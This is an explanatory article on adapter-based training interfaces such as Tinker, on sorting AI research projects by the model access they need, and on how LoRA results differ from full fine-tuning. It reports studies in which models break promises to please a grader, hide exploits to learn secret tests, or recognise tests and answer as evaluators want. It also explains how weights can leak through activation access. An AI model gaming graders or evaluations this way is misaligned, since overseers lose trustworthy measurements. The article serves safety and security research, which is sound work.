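# Which AI research cannot be done through adapter-based training interfaces

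## What an adapter-based training interface lets a researcher do

A large language model is a program that predicts text using a very large set of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Researchers often want to train a model further, to change its behaviour or to study how training affects it. They usually do this by loading the weights onto machines that run their own code. An adapter-based training interface is a remote service that lets them do some kinds of training without loading the weights themselves. The original weights stay on a server and never change. Training changes only a small add-on, the adapter, and the researcher directs it through a small set of network calls.

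### What happens in training

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, a sequence of tokens goes through many layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplications by matrices of weights. Each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, and the final output is a probability for each possible next token. Training code usually uses the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, which is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones.

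The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did. When the aim is to imitate example text, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative sum of the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next in the text. A token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11.

The backward pass runs from the loss back through the layers and finds, for each trainable number, how the loss changes when that number changes slightly. These values make up the gradient. An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into an update. The simplest one subtracts the gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. Adam, the common default, keeps a running average of each number's gradient and another of the gradient squared, and uses them to give every number its own step size. The cycle then repeats with the next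 batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

Full-parameter training can change every weight in the model. It needs a lot of memory because, for each weight, the machines must store the weight itself, its gradient, and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps.

### How an adapter changes a model

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix *W* with *n* rows and *n* columns. LoRA leaves *W* alone, and the model computes with this matrix in its place:

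*W′ = W + sBA*

Here *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. The number *r* is the rank. Training changes only *B* and *A*. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* leaves out the scaling factor for simplicity. The company's research post *LoRA Without Regret* includes a factor of 1/*r*, which keeps the best learning rate roughly the same across ranks.

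A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67,108,864 entries. At rank 32, *A* and *B* each have 8,192 × 32 = 262,144 entries, so there are 524,288 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the number in the full matrix. For an *n* × *n* matrix at rank *r*, the share is 2*r*/*n*, so it doubles when the rank doubles and shrinks as the matrix gets larger.

Although *B* and *A* are small, their product is a full 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, so an adapter can change every entry of *W′* at once, but not independently. For any input, the adapter adds a combination of the same 32 directions to the output. Thinking Machines finds that this limit doesn't measurably hurt performance in reinforcement learning or on small datasets, though LoRA falls behind full-parameter training on large datasets.

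The base weights still take part in every training step. Suppose a layer maps activations *x* to *y* = *Wx* + *sBAx*, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*. The gradient for *B* is then *s* *g*(*Ax*)ᵀ and the gradient for *A* is *s* *B*ᵀ*g* *x*ᵀ. Neither formula contains *W*, but computing *y* and carrying *g* back to the layer below both require it, so only a machine that holds the whole model can train the adapter. The interface is possible because the researcher doesn't need to be on that machine.

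### The calls, with Tinker as the worked case

Thinking Machines Lab launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in October 2025 and opened it to general use on 12 December (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025). Customers write an ordinary Python script that runs on a machine without GPUs. The company schedules the work, allocates processors and handles checkpoints (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

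To start a run, the researcher chooses a base model, a rank (32 by default), an optimizer and the groups of layers that get adapters. The server then creates a new adapter. The researcher does almost everything else with a few calls, which Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference and its companion pages define as follows.

| Call | The researcher sends | The server computes | What comes back |
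|---|---|---|---|
| forward_backward | Training examples as tokens, and the name of a loss | A forward and a backward pass; it adds the resulting gradient to a running total | The log-probability of each target token, and summary metrics such as the loss |
| optim_step | A learning rate and other optimizer settings | One update of *B* and *A* from the accumulated gradient | An acknowledgement |
| sample | A prompt as tokens, the number of answers wanted, a length limit, a temperature | New text from the base model plus adapter | The generated tokens and, on request, log-probabilities |
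| save_state | A name and, optionally, an expiry time | A stored copy of the adapter and the optimizer's running averages | A path to the stored copy |
| create_training_client_from_state_with_optimizer | That path | The restored adapter and averages | A training session that continues where the old one stopped |

A toy example in an early edition of Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* puts these calls together. It trains a model to translate English into Pig Latin using seven phrases, among them "banana split" with the answer "anana-bay plit-say". The script turns each phrase and its answer into tokens, then multiplies the loss by 0 for tokens in the English prompt and by 1 for tokens in the answer, so that only the answer counts. It calls forward_backward and optim_step six times on the same seven phrases, saves the adapter for sampling, and asks for eight translations of "coffee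 break". The output includes "offe-bay eak-bay", which is wrong but recognisably Pig Latin, and about what one should expect from seven examples.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, uses the same calls in a different order. The script calls sample to get attempts, scores them on the researcher's side by any method, such as running tests on code or having another model grade them, and sends them back through forward_backward with a number for each token that sets how strongly to encourage or discourage it. After optim_step, the next attempts come from the updated adapter. The scoring method can change without any change to the server, and much current research consists of changing that method.

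Safety research can also be done this way. Stanford researchers trained a 20-billion-parameter open model so that its written reasoning would show more clearly what had influenced its answers. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* product page reports that a monitor's accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 held-out examples. The result comes from one run with one random seed, and the page is meant to sell the service, so the size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. But the example shows that a team can run an oversight experiment without handling the model's weights.

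What the calls return matters more for sorting research than which calls are available. According to its reference entry, forward_backward returns "loss, and gradients", but the fields in Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* are a type name, a set of outputs for each example, and metrics. There is no field for the gradient, which stays on the server until optim_step uses it. A researcher could in principle recover the adapter's gradient by exporting the adapter before and after a single Adam step and solving for the gradient from the difference. This would be slow, and it would not recover gradients for the base weights, because the server doesn't need to compute them.

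For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the metrics also show how evenly tokens spread over those sub-networks, averaged over layers. This is one of the few measurements of the model's internals that the interface provides.

The researcher also has limited control over the optimizer. With Adam, they can set the learning rate, the decay rates of its two moving averages, a small stabilising constant, weight decay and a cap on the size of the gradient. In 2026 Thinking Machines added its own optimizer, Dimuon. According to the company's *What's new* page, Dimuon reached lower loss in fewer steps than Adam in supervised tests and did about equally well in reinforcement learning. The researcher picks one of the two at the start of a run and cannot switch midway.

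When sampling, a researcher can request not only generated text but also the log-probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, of the most likely alternatives at each position, or of particular tokens named in advance. Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* reference mentions server-side limits on how many alternatives one request can cover, so a caller may see only some of the model's predictions at each position.

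Other companies have adopted much the same calls. Fireworks, which rents out computing for AI models, describes its training client as compatible with Tinker's in its *Introduction* to the service. Together AI's *API Reference* documents server software that has the same operations and also accepts full-parameter sessions. Tinker itself remains LoRA-only. Its early manual listed full-parameter training among the features the company expected to add, but Thinking Machines' current *Tinker* documentation page rules it out.

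### Custom losses see only log-probabilities

Tinker has built-in losses for the common cases, and a researcher who needs another can write it as a Python function. This gives researchers a lot of freedom, but the function receives only the training data and the model's log-probabilities for the target tokens.

Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* page explains how this works without sending the researcher's function to the server. If the log-probabilities are ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, the researcher's loss is *f*(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N).

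1. The server runs a forward pass and sends back ℓ₁ to ℓ_N.
2. The researcher's machine computes *f* and its slope with respect to each log-probability, *c*ᵢ = ∂*f*/∂ℓᵢ.
3. The researcher's machine sends the numbers *c*ᵢ to the server, which treats them as constants and runs forward_backward on the simple sum Σ *c*ᵢℓᵢ.

The gradient of that sum with respect to the adapter is Σ *c*ᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ, where θ stands for the numbers in *B* and *A*. By the chain rule, this is also the gradient of *f*, so the method is exact. It needs an extra forward pass, so it uses 1.5 times the arithmetic and can take up to three times as long.

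Much research is possible within this boundary. Direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, needs only the log-probabilities of both. Another of the company's examples trains a model on a multiple-choice question by comparing the four answer letters with each other and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. But a loss that penalises a pattern in a middle layer's activations cannot be used, because *f* does not receive those activations and the server has no instruction to differentiate through them separately.

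Some research fits the interface only after it is altered. MIT researchers developed a method called self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a model learns from a second copy of itself that has seen expert demonstrations. In their paper, they compare the two copies' predictions over the full vocabulary and keep the teacher's weights at a running average of the student's. The Thinking Machines recipe for Tinker uses only the most likely tokens and a fixed teacher. The company doesn't say that the interface forced either change, but both are what one would expect from a service that returns a limited number of log-probabilities and has no function for averaging checkpoints. Anyone who moves a project onto such an interface should check for changes like these, because the experiment will still run and produce a result despite them.

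Thinking Machines' newest *ServiceClient* reference, for a software version the company released on 7 November 2026, describes an early test feature that uploads a custom loss and runs it on the server, where the server supports this. The function can use only standard mathematical operations, with no outside libraries and no branching on computed values. Running the loss on the server removes the round trip, but researchers face the same limit as before because the function still starts from log-probabilities.

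### Why a company would put one in front of its own models

Researchers at an AI company ordinarily train models by running code on machines that hold the weights, and code that can read the weights can usually copy them. An AI agent that runs experiments for a researcher has the same access, as does an outsider who has stolen the researcher's password. If the company moves these users to an adapter-based interface, they can still train and sample from the model, but they receive only tokens, log-probabilities and perhaps an adapter, which is useless without the model it belongs to. The company can then restrict full access to the people who maintain the server, and it has only a narrow channel to monitor and limit for everyone else. A thief with access to the interface could still collect a large number of the model's answers and train an imitation on them, though the imitation would be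 less valuable than a copy, and a flaw in the server could expose everything. How much a company gains depends on how many of its researchers can switch to the interface, which Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has tried to estimate.

Today's public services don't test this idea, because their base models are not secret. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists only open-weight models, which anyone may download, from the Chinese and American developers of Kimi, GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Nemotron and GPT-OSS. The full weights of the company's own Inkling are also on the public model library Hugging Face, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Customers pay Thinking Machines so that they don't have to run large clusters themselves. They can also export trained weights for use elsewhere. A company with a secret model would have to restrict this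 feature to the adapter alone or switch it off, since a file with the adapter already added into *W* would reveal the model.

A second difference makes Tinker look more permissive than the same calls would be inside a frontier company. A Tinker customer whose experiment doesn't fit the interface can download the open model and run the experiment on rented machines. A researcher working on a protected model can't do this without switching to a stand-in model that is smaller, older or public.

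### What the calls do not offer

Five things are missing from Tinker's calls, and each one shuts out a different kind of work.

- Reading the base weights. No call returns *W* or any part of it for a protected model, so a researcher cannot inspect, compare or edit the matrices directly.
- Reading activations. The calls return log-probabilities from the end of the forward pass and nothing that the layers computed on the way, apart from averaged metrics.
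- Changing the model's code. A researcher chooses a model by name and decides which groups of layers get adapters, but cannot add a layer, swap the attention mechanism or alter the order of operations.
- Replacing the optimizer. Adam and Dimuon have adjustable settings, and there is no call that accepts a different update rule.
- Starting from random weights. Every run begins from a model that somebody has already trained, or from a saved adapter for one. Only the new adapter gets a random start.

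## How to sort research projects by the access they need

Someone who wants to move a company's researchers onto an adapter-based interface has to decide project by project whether the move will work. The experiments a project runs are a better guide than the name of its research area. Two teams may both say they work on interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, even though one reads the model's written reasoning and the other edits its weight matrices.

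### Four questions, in order

1. What must the project read? List every quantity that has to reach the researcher, and leave out anything the experiment only uses along the way. Text and the log-probabilities of chosen tokens come through the interface. Activations, gradients and weights do not.
2. What must it change? An adapter can change behaviour through examples or scores. Changes to activations, particular weights, the architecture or the optimizer don't fit.
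3. Whose code must run next to the weights? Usually less than people assume. Data preparation, scoring and the programs that let a model use tools can all run elsewhere, and on Tinker and Fireworks AI's service even a custom loss runs on the researcher's machine. For whatever is left, ask whether the server's maintainers could write it once, check it and offer it to everyone. If the researcher expects to rewrite it every afternoon, they couldn't.
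4. Must it use the most capable model, or will a smaller, older or open stand-in do?

The stand-in question comes last because it's the hardest. Anyone who reads the experiment's code can answer the other three, but finding out whether a stand-in is good enough usually takes a separate experiment.

The answers lead to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
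| Passes as it is | The existing calls cover everything the project reads and changes | Move it to the interface |
| Cannot pass but can use a stand-in model | A call is missing, and the conclusion would hold on another model | Give the team full access to the stand-in |
| Could pass with an added server-side operation | The project needs the protected model, and the missing step is a fixed computation with a limited result | Build the operation, and restrict access until it exists |
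| Needs the weights | The project needs the protected model, and the researcher's own changing code must handle its internals | Approve named people on secured machines |

Some projects could use either a stand-in or a server-side operation. The stand-in is quicker for one team, while an operation is worth building when several teams would use it. It also helps to sort the steps of a project separately. A team that trains forty adapters and analyses activations once needs access to the weights only for the analysis. It can train through the interface and ask a colleague with clearance to do the analysis.

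### A checklist of kinds of access

People tend to forget things when they list the access a project needs. The taxonomy in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) works well as a checklist. Bucknall and Trager wrote it for AI companies deciding what to offer outside researchers, but the same items apply to employees.

In the table, logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Attention patterns record how strongly each token draws on the others. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and the residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The right-hand column uses Tinker as the example of an adapter-based interface.

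| Category | Item | Does the interface cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Basic sampling | Yes |
| | Logits and probabilities | Partly: log-probabilities for a limited number of tokens |
| | Choice of sampling algorithm | Partly: settings such as temperature |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised | Yes, on an adapter |
| | Custom loss | Partly: only losses computed from log-probabilities |
| | Reinforcement learning | Yes, on an adapter |
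| Inspecting | Parameters | No, except the adapter's own |
| | Activations and attention | No |
| | Gradients | No: the server keeps them |
| | Embeddings and residual stream | No |
| | Researcher's own calculation on any of these | No |
| Modifying | Parameters | Only by training an adapter |
| | Activations and attention | No |
| | Embeddings and residual stream | No |
| | Researcher's own calculation that alters any of these | No |
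| Background information | Training data | Depends on what the company shares |
| | Checkpoints from the original training | Only if the company lists them as base models |
| | Model families | Only if the company lists them as base models |
| | Architecture, size and training procedure | Depends on what the company shares |

Fine-tuning access has changed most. When Bucknall and Trager checked the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2023, only OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning as standard, and none offered custom losses or reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' Tinker now supports all three and includes several ready-made losses for reinforcement learning. In 2023, none of the three companies let outsiders inspect or modify model internals.

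In a model family, the models differ along one chosen dimension, such as size, so that a researcher can attribute a change in behaviour to that dimension. A service can offer many models without offering a family. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that Tinker's models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but they come from several developers and differ in many ways at once.

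Background information is easy to leave off the list because no experiment's code calls it. Eight of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed complained that they lacked it. In one published case, a writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned that the model had never had that training. Others couldn't tell whether OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained the whole model or a small part of it, so they didn't know what to compare it with. A company that runs an adapter-based interface can easily avoid that problem by publishing the rank, the scaling factor and the layers that get adapters.

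The categories are less separate than a table suggests. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) calls existing taxonomies provisional and points out that access to one part of a model can reveal another. The clearest case is that activations can reveal weights. If a researcher can choose the input *x* to a layer and read the output *Wx*, then *n* linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for an *n* × *n* matrix *W*. In practice the researcher chooses text rather than *x*, but can still collect pairs of *x* and *Wx* by reading the activations on both sides of the layer. A lead therefore has reason to treat a request to read activations freely almost as seriously as a request for the weights.

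### Working on internals without seeing the values

The third outcome depends on a point in Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy, that a researcher may be able to probe or modify a model's internals without seeing the numbers involved. Many projects that seem to need the weights need only the result of a computation on them.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, for instance whether the model treats a statement as true. Suppose a layer produces 8,192 activations, written as a vector *h*. A simple probe computes

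*p = σ(w·h + b)*

where *w* is a list of 8,192 fitted numbers, *b* is one more, and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher sends labelled texts. The server runs the model on them, fits *w* and *b* on most of the texts, and returns the probe's accuracy on the rest. The researcher learns whether the layer carries the information and never receives an activation.

Anthropic has used something similar on its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that a monitor that reads activations detected signs that the model was aware of being graded in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. People can use that figure without seeing the activations behind it.

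Modifying works much the same way. In an ablation, the server sets one component's output to zero, or to its average, and reports how much the probability of the right answer falls. Repeating this for every attention head in a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer gives a map of 5,120 numbers that shows how much the right answer depends on each head. One interviewee thought this kind of mapping could be done through an interface. Another objected that it would reveal the architecture, and it would, since the map's dimensions show the number of layers and heads. That matters less inside a company, where many researchers already know the architecture, than for outsiders.

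The operation has to limit what it returns, though. If researchers can supply their own *w* and read *w·h* exactly, they can set one entry of *w* to 1 and the rest to 0 to get a single activation. After 8,192 such calls, they have the whole vector. Fitting the probe on the server and returning only its accuracy makes this much harder.

Some research can't be done through an operation, however well the company designs it. In 2023, when interpretability had few standard methods, one interviewee said that for this work "you'd need everything", including full access to the model's code. An operation can only offer a method that somebody has already standardised, so researchers who are still looking for a method and don't yet know what they will need to compute need the weights or a stand-in.

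### When a stand-in model will do

Seven of the twelve interviewees mentioned abilities that smaller models lack. One wanted to study how a model handles variables, such as when someone tells it that X means sunflowers and Y means something else, then keeps talking about X and Y. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this easily. The large open models, whose internals the researcher could have examined, struggled with it, and the researcher doubted it was worth looking for the mechanism in a model that couldn't do the task. By the four questions, the project had no valid substitute model and needed either an added operation or access to the weights.

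Open models have improved a great deal since then, and I would expect the current ones to manage X and Y.

When the newest protected model gains new abilities, the shortage of access shifts to research on those abilities, so a research lead should sort the projects again when a better open model comes out.

Højmark and colleagues, at the nonprofit Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran the same experiment on several models, and their results show how far a stand-in can mislead, though the study wasn't about stand-ins. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes. The grader is the automated process that scores answers in training. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of a model on thousands of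 invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The team did this with an early and a late checkpoint from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run without safety training.

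| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A team that used the early checkpoint as a stand-in for the late one would have reported a mild effect when the late checkpoint's was severe. The two models shared an architecture and a developer, and the late one was trained from the early one, which is a closer match than most stand-ins offer. The difference remains in log-odds, where a rate *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The gaps are then about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the percentage scale does not explain the difference.

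Testing a stand-in starts with writing down the claim that the project is meant to support. A claim about a method, such as whether a new kind of probe can work at all, requires little of the model. Bucknall and Trager noted that most interpretability research in 2023 used small toy models, some with as few as four attention heads. A claim about the direction of an effect requires more, and a claim about its size on the protected model requires the most. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models before and after other researchers had trained them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 on Kimi K2.5. Results from either model would have given the right direction for the other, but no usable estimate of the size.

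The team should next check that the stand-in shows the behaviour often enough for the rate to fall as well as rise. This needs only sampling, so the team can also run the check on the protected model through the interface and compare the results. On one of the tests, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote the defensive style of code that the researchers were measuring, and the estimates there were too uncertain to be much use.

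The team can then run whatever part of the experiment the interface allows on both the protected model and the stand-in. If a project trains an adapter and then studies the activations, the team can still do the training on the protected model. If that training changes both models' behaviour by similar amounts, the stand-in is more believable for the activation study, which the team can't check on the protected model. This isn't proof, because two models can behave the same way through different internal processes. To judge what counts as similar, the team needs to know how much results vary between repeats. Højmark and colleagues repeated one training run five times on a smaller model with reshuffled documents and got final rates between 82% and 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain a difference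 like the one between the o3 checkpoints.

It also helps to use two or more stand-ins that differ in size or stage of training. If the effect keeps growing as the stand-ins get closer to the protected model, the team shouldn't use any of them to estimate how large the effect is in that model.

A wrong choice of stand-in most often shows up as a null result, which has at least two possible explanations: the stand-in may lack the property, or the method may have failed. Højmark and colleagues warn that they couldn't tell these apart on a new model, because they had needed many rounds of adjustment to make the method reliable. The remedy is to test the method on models trained to have a known property. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and checked that the measurement identified whom each version was trained to please. It mostly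 did, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team thinks this was partly because gpt-oss-120b leaned that way before any training. Since a stand-in may already have such tendencies, the change from its starting point is a better guide than the final level.

A clear positive result that doesn't carry over from the stand-in to the protected model is the worse case, because the stand-in's data won't reveal the problem. Before anyone makes an important decision based on a stand-in result, somebody with access to the protected model should repeat one decisive measurement on it.

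### Three projects, sorted

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. As Højmark and colleagues recount, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test software. This evaluation reads text and tool calls and changes nothing in the model. The test software can run on the evaluator's machine and call the server for each reply. No other model could stand in, because the claim is about this one, but the project can be done as planned with only sampling access. Establishing why the model cheats would be a different project, which would have to be sorted separately and might well require reading activations.

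Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, trained models to predict world events. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the most successful entrants in forecasting tournaments had combined an off-the-shelf model, such as GPT-5, with software that gathers relevant background, and Mantic wanted to see whether a model trained for forecasting would do better. Mantic needed only to read the model's forecasts and change its behaviour by training. The software that gathers background and scores predictions doesn't need access to the weights. An adapter-based interface is therefore enough for this project too, and Mantic did it on Tinker. A team inside a frontier company could run the same project on a protected model without anyone on the team being able to copy the model.

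The reward-seeking study is harder to place. The researchers examine only ordinary outputs (the model's code, actions and written reasoning), but they also need to change the model's beliefs. They could have tried to do this with sampling alone, by stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They decided against relying on this because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In their trials, GPT-5.5 did so and gave the answer it inferred the evaluator wanted. The project therefore needs training, but only the simplest kind, next-token prediction on about 20 million tokens of documents. For the open models, the team did this through Tinker, with rank-32 adapters.

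The project's unusual requirement is four checkpoints from the same o3 run, which the researchers needed to show that reward-seeking grew during training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairings of authorities and two directions. All 144 training runs fit the existing calls if the company lists the four checkpoints as base models. Listing them requires no new computation, though the server then has to hold and protect four full models. Without these checkpoints the project can't run at all, because no other model can show what happened during o3's training.

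The remaining difference is that the team trained the o3 checkpoints with full-parameter training and used adapters only on the open models. The method doesn't obviously require full-parameter training, and adapters did instil the beliefs in the open models. But a lead who moved the o3 runs to an adapter-based interface would be assuming that adapters would produce the same results on o3. It would be worth doing a few of the 144 runs both ways before relying on the rest.

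## When adapter training gives a different answer from full training

The reward-seeking study compared results from full-parameter training on o3 with results from adapter training on the open models. That comparison is reasonable only if both kinds of training would lead to the same conclusion, which they often would. But an experiment can run without error through an adapter-based interface and still produce a finding that disappears when training can change every weight.

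Most comparisons measure whether adapter training teaches a model a task as well as full-parameter training does. Safety researchers also need to know whether the two methods produce models that behave the same way outside that task, and far fewer people have measured this.

### How much an adapter can learn

The evidence most favourable to adapters is *LoRA Without Regret*, which Thinking Machines published in September 2025, just before it launched Tinker. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and with full-parameter training, using two public datasets, Tulu3 for following instructions and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. It searched for the best learning rate in every condition and compared losses instead of test scores. High-rank adapters and full-parameter training followed nearly the same loss curve. Low-rank adapters followed it at first but then learned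 more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed.

Whether adapter training matches full training depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. Adapters needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full training, so a researcher who copies the rate from a full-training recipe will undertrain the adapter. Adapters also had to cover the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on only the attention layers did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward layers, though both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters. In a test on 10,000 examples, large batches hurt adapters more than full training at every rank, probably because training a product *BA* works differently from training *W* directly.

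An adapter's parameter count gives a rough estimate of how much training data it can absorb. Thinking Machines cites earlier work that found networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and notes that a typical dataset contains about 1 bit of information per token. A rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million trainable parameters, so it could store about 175 million bits, the information in roughly 175 million tokens. The reward-seeking study trained on about 20 million tokens, far below that limit.

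Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity. In the common policy-gradient methods, each attempt gets one score, which carries only about one bit however long the attempt is. One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on the same 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable parameters, and it matched full-parameter training. Adapters also matched it in a larger test on harder problems with Qwen3-8B.

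The argument applies only to training in which each attempt earns a single score. Self-distillation scores every token against a teacher's predictions, so the model can learn far more from each attempt. The count also gives no information about which of the many possible solutions training will find.

Thinking Machines sells adapter training, so independent replications of its results are useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that adapter training matched full training on Qwen3-4B with little data, and it found the same tenfold difference in learning rate. Baseten (2025), which hosts AI models, tested a clinical note-writing task. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, while rank 8 and above kept up.

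### Where adapters fall behind

Adapter training and full training differ most clearly on large datasets. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or much smaller sets of questions and answers. The table gives the share of test problems solved at each method's best point in training.

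| Training data | Adapter, rank 256 | Full-parameter training |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Coding questions and answers, 73 million tokens | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Maths questions and answers, 103 million tokens | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The bit count predicts the first two rows. A rank-256 adapter on this model has about 640 million trainable parameters and can store 1.3 billion bits, while the text contains some 20 billion. But at low ranks the count overestimates how much an adapter can learn. A rank-16 adapter can store about 80 million bits, so the 73 million tokens of coding questions should just fit, yet it solved only 35.8% of the problems after four passes through the data. A project lead would be safer relying on the count only when the adapter can store several times as many bits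 as the data contains.

Noise can also hide small gaps between adapter training and full training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2022 study which found that many earlier claims that the two were equal relied on the same data to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. With separate data for each step and 10 to 20 repeats, LoRA trailed full training by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Few customers would notice a gap of that size, but it is larger than many effects researchers try to measure.

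Most later reinforcement learning results agree with Thinking Machines. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA matched or slightly beat full-parameter training when LLaMA-7B was trained on human feedback. *SRPO* (2026) presents a method that has a model reflect on its attempts. With this method, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full-parameter accuracy on a 30-problem maths contest, a difference of less than one problem.

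*Judging the Judges* (2026) found an exception. It compared three ways of producing a reward from AI judges. With full-parameter training, the resulting models scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330. With rank-32 adapters and the same compute budget, all three scored 0.295. The paper attributes this to the adapter's limited capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the bit count. A learning rate too low for adapters could produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had only the adapter runs would have concluded that the choice of reward made no difference.

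### What differs inside the weights

Two models can reach the same score with very different weights. Researchers compare them with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …*

Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the weights after full-parameter training and used singular value decomposition to split the difference into pieces. Each piece responds to one input direction *v* and produces one output direction *u*, with a strength given by the singular value *σ*. The difference had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. Full-parameter training had made many small changes, which no low-rank adapter could copy exactly.

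In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the ten strongest directions in each trained matrix with every direction in the original matrix. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a direction as new, and called it an intruder dimension, if its highest similarity to any original direction was below a chosen threshold. Adapter-trained models had many intruder dimensions, while fully trained models had almost none. The Llama-2 checkpoints in this study came from Biderman and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

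The team tested whether intruders matter by weakening only the strongest one in each matrix. In a maths model with a rank-256 adapter, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but undid a third of the damage to the model's general language ability. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength made that damage worse. So the intruders caused some of the forgetting but contributed little to the task.

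Even so, adapter training usually causes less forgetting than full-parameter training. After training on coding questions, Biderman and colleagues' rank-64 model averaged 50.9% on unrelated tests, against 41.4% for the fully trained one. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite when they trained RoBERTa, a small model, on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the adapter-trained models lost earlier skills faster than the fully trained ones. This result may not apply to Tinker, which can keep training a single adapter, but it should concern anyone who simulates a long training history by merging one adapter after another.

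A higher rank helps only if the scaling is right. The adapter's multiplier is a scaling constant, α, divided by the rank. Intruders disappeared at rank 2,048 in the maths model, but when the team held α at 8, even models with very high-rank adapters had intruders and forgot more. Someone who raises the rank to imitate full-parameter training therefore needs to know how the service sets the multiplier.

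Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, but adapter and full-parameter training still differ. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a LoRA run moved the weights about a seventh as far as a full-parameter run. The LoRA run also left the embedding and unembedding layers unchanged, while the full-parameter run changed both.

### Whether safety findings carry over

Much safety research already relies on adapters. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models for testing auditors, uses rank-64 adapters to give the models hidden behaviours. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains its misaligned models with rank-32 adapters and cites Thinking Machines' advice on which layers to adapt. That advice is based on losses and rewards, but safety studies often measure side effects of training that neither would reveal.

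#### Emergent misalignment

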